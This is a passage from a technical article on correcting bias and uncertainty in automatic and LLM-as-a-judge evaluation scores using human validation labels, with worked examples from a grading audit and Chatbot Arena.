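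The automatic score was still 47.3%, compared with a human score of 44.1%. High agreement limits bias only loosely, because the errors can all be in the same direction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a grader that agrees with people on a share $r$ of outputs can have a bias of up to $1 - r$ in either direction. Here the maximum is 3.6 points, and the actual bias was 3.2 because 61 of the 64 errors were false acceptances. Two systems could have biases in opposite directions, so 96.4% agreement guarantees the right order only for systems more than 7.1 points apart. Leading models often differ by two points or less, and guaranteeing the order of models two points apart would require 99% agreement for each model.

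Actual errors may be much more even than this worst case, which is why it helps to report them for each system. The counts below follow from the published accuracy and agreement of each run:

| Run | Automatic score (%) | Human score (%) | False acceptances | False rejections | Unacceptable answers accepted, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 33.3 | 28.7 | 14 | 0 | 6.5% (3.9 to 10.7) |
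| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 38.0 | 34.0 | 12 | 0 | 6.1% (3.5 to 10.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0 | 43.0 | 12 | 0 | 7.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0 | 53.3 | 11 | 0 | 7.9% (4.4 to 13.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main run | 55.3 | 52.3 | 9 | 0 | 6.3% (3.3 to 11.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, additional run | 53.0 | 53.0 | 3 | 3 | 2.1% (0.7 to 6.1) |

Five of the runs lost between 3.0 and 4.7 points under human review, and the sixth lost nothing. Only the two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped places, so automatic grading ranked these models well enough but overstated their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the grader, but it was no more lenient with its own answers than with the others. The audit gives one verdict per answer and doesn't report how often the three reviewers agreed, so some of the 64 disagreements may be over answers on which people would also differ.

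### Correcting a score by inverting the error rates

A researcher who knows a metric's error rates can work backwards from its score, $s = f + (t - f)p$, to the manual score $p$. (As before, $t$ and $f$ are the shares of acceptable and unacceptable outputs that the metric marks right.) Solving for $p$ gives

$$\hat p = \frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. It works equally well for exact match or any other rule that gives a yes-or-no result.

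In the *VisualNeedle* audit, $t$ is 0.996 and $f$ is 0.061. The corrected score is (0.473 − 0.061) / (0.996 − 0.061), or 0.441, which equals the human score because both rates came from the same answers. The formula is more useful for systems of a different quality. With these error rates, the grader would give 24.8% to a system with a human score of 20%, and 80.9% to one with a human score of 80%. It overstates the first score by 4.8 points and the second by 0.9, so subtracting the audit's 3.2-point difference from every system's score would be wrong for both.

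The corrected score inherits the uncertainty of the rates. With $N$ outputs that only the metric has scored, and a validation sample in which people accept $n_1$ outputs and reject $n_0$, its approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{N} + \frac{p^2\,t(1-t)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right]$$

The correction becomes unreliable when its denominator, $t - f$, is small. If a metric marks 60% of acceptable outputs and 40% of unacceptable ones as correct, $t - f$ is 0.2, and dividing by it multiplies every sampling error by five.

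Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate the grader's error rates and predicted each model's win rate on the rest. The bias shrank for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95 to 99 of 100 random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

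### Correcting a score by adding the average difference

A simpler correction needs no error rates. The researcher takes the metric's average over the $N$ outputs that nobody has scored by hand and adds the average difference between human and metric in the validation sample. With $h_i$ and $m_i$ for the human and metric scores of the $n$ sampled outputs, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar m_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)$$

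This is the core of a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. If the sample is a random draw from the same outputs, the metric's expected score cancels out and leaves the expected human score, however bad the metric is. The differences can be fractions, so the method also works for token F1.

The two parts come from separate outputs, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}$$

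Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the metric's scores and $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the differences. When there are many unlabelled outputs, the first term is close to zero. Averaging the human scores alone would give a variance of $\sigma_h^2/n$, so in that case using the metric reduces the variance whenever the differences vary less than the human scores do.

In the audit, the difference is −1 for the 61 false acceptances, +1 for the three false rejections and 0 for the rest. The average is −0.0322 and the average square is 64/1,800, or 0.0356, so

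$$\sigma_d^2 = 0.0356 - 0.0322^2 = 0.0345, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = 0.441 \times 0.559 = 0.2465$$

The ratio is 7.1, so each human label adds about as much precision as seven labels used alone. This is because the labels are needed only to estimate the grader's rare errors, rather than the whole variation between right and wrong answers. With 200 labels, the 95% interval would be ±2.6 points instead of ±6.9. Estimating the score within three points would take 148 labels instead of 1,053.

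The gain is smaller when unlabelled outputs are scarce. With 200 labels and 1,600 other outputs, the interval extends 3.6 points and each label does the work of fewer than four. (That is the uncertainty about how the system would do on further questions of the same kind. If the researcher only wants the manual score for one fixed set of outputs, the metric's average over the set is known exactly and the factor stays at seven.)

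The researcher can also give the metric less weight:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda(\bar m_N - \bar m_n)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 leaves the metric out. When there are many unlabelled outputs, the best value is $r\sigma_h/\sigma_m$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between metric and human scores. This is also the least-squares slope for rescaling a metric. The variance is then $\sigma_h^2(1 - r^2)/n$, the same as $n/(1 - r^2)$ labels would give without the metric.

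### What a human label is worth

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare both corrections and prove that the average difference gives a lower variance than inverting the error rates. How much lower depends on the metric. The table applies the formulas to the audit and to the Natural Questions answers that Wang and colleagues scored by string matching, assuming unlimited unlabelled outputs:

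| Correction | One label's worth, *VisualNeedle* grader | One label's worth, string matching |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting the error rates | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Adding the average difference | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Average difference with the best weight | 7.4 | 1.9 |

The string rule rejected a fifth of the acceptable answers, so correcting its scores by inverting its error rates would give a slightly less precise result than ignoring the metric and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven model graders was accurate enough to improve on human scoring alone. If a grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time for this correction to reduce the number of human labels needed.

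The savings also have a theoretical limit when the grader is no more accurate than the system it grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased correction can then at most halve the number of labels needed for a given precision. In their experiments, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones. The factor of seven in the *VisualNeedle* audit is consistent with this limit because the grader had the reference answer. It judged 96% of the answers correctly, while the models had answered only 44% of the questions correctly. A grader that has to work out the answer itself doesn't have this advantage over a strong system.

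A model grader can rank strong systems in reverse order. This happens when the model grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every system under test is right wherever the grader is right. The systems then differ only on questions the grader gets wrong, where it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so more accurate systems get lower scores.

Researchers can get more from a fixed number of labels by collecting more of them for the kinds of output on which the metric predicts human ratings poorly, as Kim (2026) shows for LLM judges in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. In the audit, the metric was wrong on 7.2% of the answers it accepted but only 0.3% of those it rejected. Assigning four fifths of the labels to accepted answers, and weighting the results, would have raised the worth of each label from about seven to nearly eleven. A few labels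 still have to go to rejected answers, because nobody knows beforehand that errors are so rare there.

### Error rates that do not carry over

Adding the average difference assumes that the metric is too high or too low by the same amount in the validation sample and in the outputs being corrected. This is true on average if the sample is drawn at random from those outputs. Inverting the error rates assumes only that $t$ and $f$ are the same in both. Lee and colleagues prefer this method because it remains valid when a new system is better or worse than the ones in the sample.

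Measuring the error rates once and reusing them for new systems can make a score more accurate or less accurate. In the audit, we corrected each run with the error rates of the other five. Five runs had scored 3.0 to 4.7 points too high, and the correction brought them within about 1.3 points of the human score. The sixth, the additional run of Gemini 3.1 Pro, already had an accurate score of 53.0%, and the correction lowered it to 49.6%, even though a different run of the same model was among those that supplied the rates.

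With a poor grader the damage is much greater. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the grader:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
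| Inverted error rates, shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverted error rates, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Average difference with adjusted weight, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result far worse and gave an interval that made it look reliable. The separate average differences got the direction right, but their interval also missed the true value. This happened because $t - f$ was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

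Fiedler recommends reporting $t - f$ for each system, with an interval for the difference between systems. A large difference suggests that the systems should not share error rates, but a small one does not guarantee that sharing them is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $t - f$ included zero and the two models were practically level, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When the grader is this weak, it is more sensible to make a weaker claim than to try corrections until the result looks right, because that adds a new source of bias.

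*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the grader's error rates in the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs. This can help when a grader is worse at one kind of answer, but people still have to score enough outputs of each kind.

### Testing whether a metric can replace an annotator

Some researchers want to know whether they can stop paying for human labels altogether. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out that no standard procedure existed to justify doing so, and propose a statistical test that needs only a modest set of human-labelled examples. The test is for data in which the same people label every item, which is rare in large projects.

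*AltRA-Test* removes that requirement. A program draws items at random with replacement, picks a fixed number of human labels for each, and calculates how well the labels agree. It then replaces one of the human labels with the model's and calculates the agreement again. After many repetitions, the model passes if agreement with its labels included is at least nearly as high as agreement among humans alone. About 100 items were often enough.

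A metric that passes is about as consistent with people as they are with each other, but its average can still be wrong. The *VisualNeedle* grader, with a kappa of 0.93, could well pass such a test and still add three points to most scores. A researcher who plans to publish the average therefore also needs an estimate of the bias.

### Following human verdicts through to the conclusion

Agreement figures also don't show whether the remaining errors affect the study's result. Knight and colleagues checked this directly in a study of an assistant that keeps summaries of old conversations and can put original passages back into its prompt. They tested whether a filter that discards passages sharing few words with the question would save much text. Across 75 questions, it changed only one prompt and saved 0.096% of the input.

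The filter's cutoff depended on a handful of low-scoring passages that, according to the automatic grader, had helped the model answer correctly. A few wrong grades could have moved the cutoff and changed the result, even if the automatic grader agreed well with the human graders overall. So the researchers had the human graders review all 27 answers the model gave using those passages.

They then replaced the automatic grades with the human ones and recalculated everything that depended on them. The number of passages that passed the filter fell from 1,082 to 1,071, or to 1,031 under the strictest reading of the marking rules. Some grades affected the labels of many passages at once, and when they carried those changes through, between 1,037 and 1,075 passages passed. In every version, the filter changed at most two of the 75 prompts, so the conclusion held.

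A second filter, which compared meanings instead of words, was more sensitive to the grades. It changed 20 prompts under the automatic grades and between 8 and 19 under the human grades. The automatic grader was therefore reliable enough for one result but noticeably less so for the other, even though its error rate was the same.
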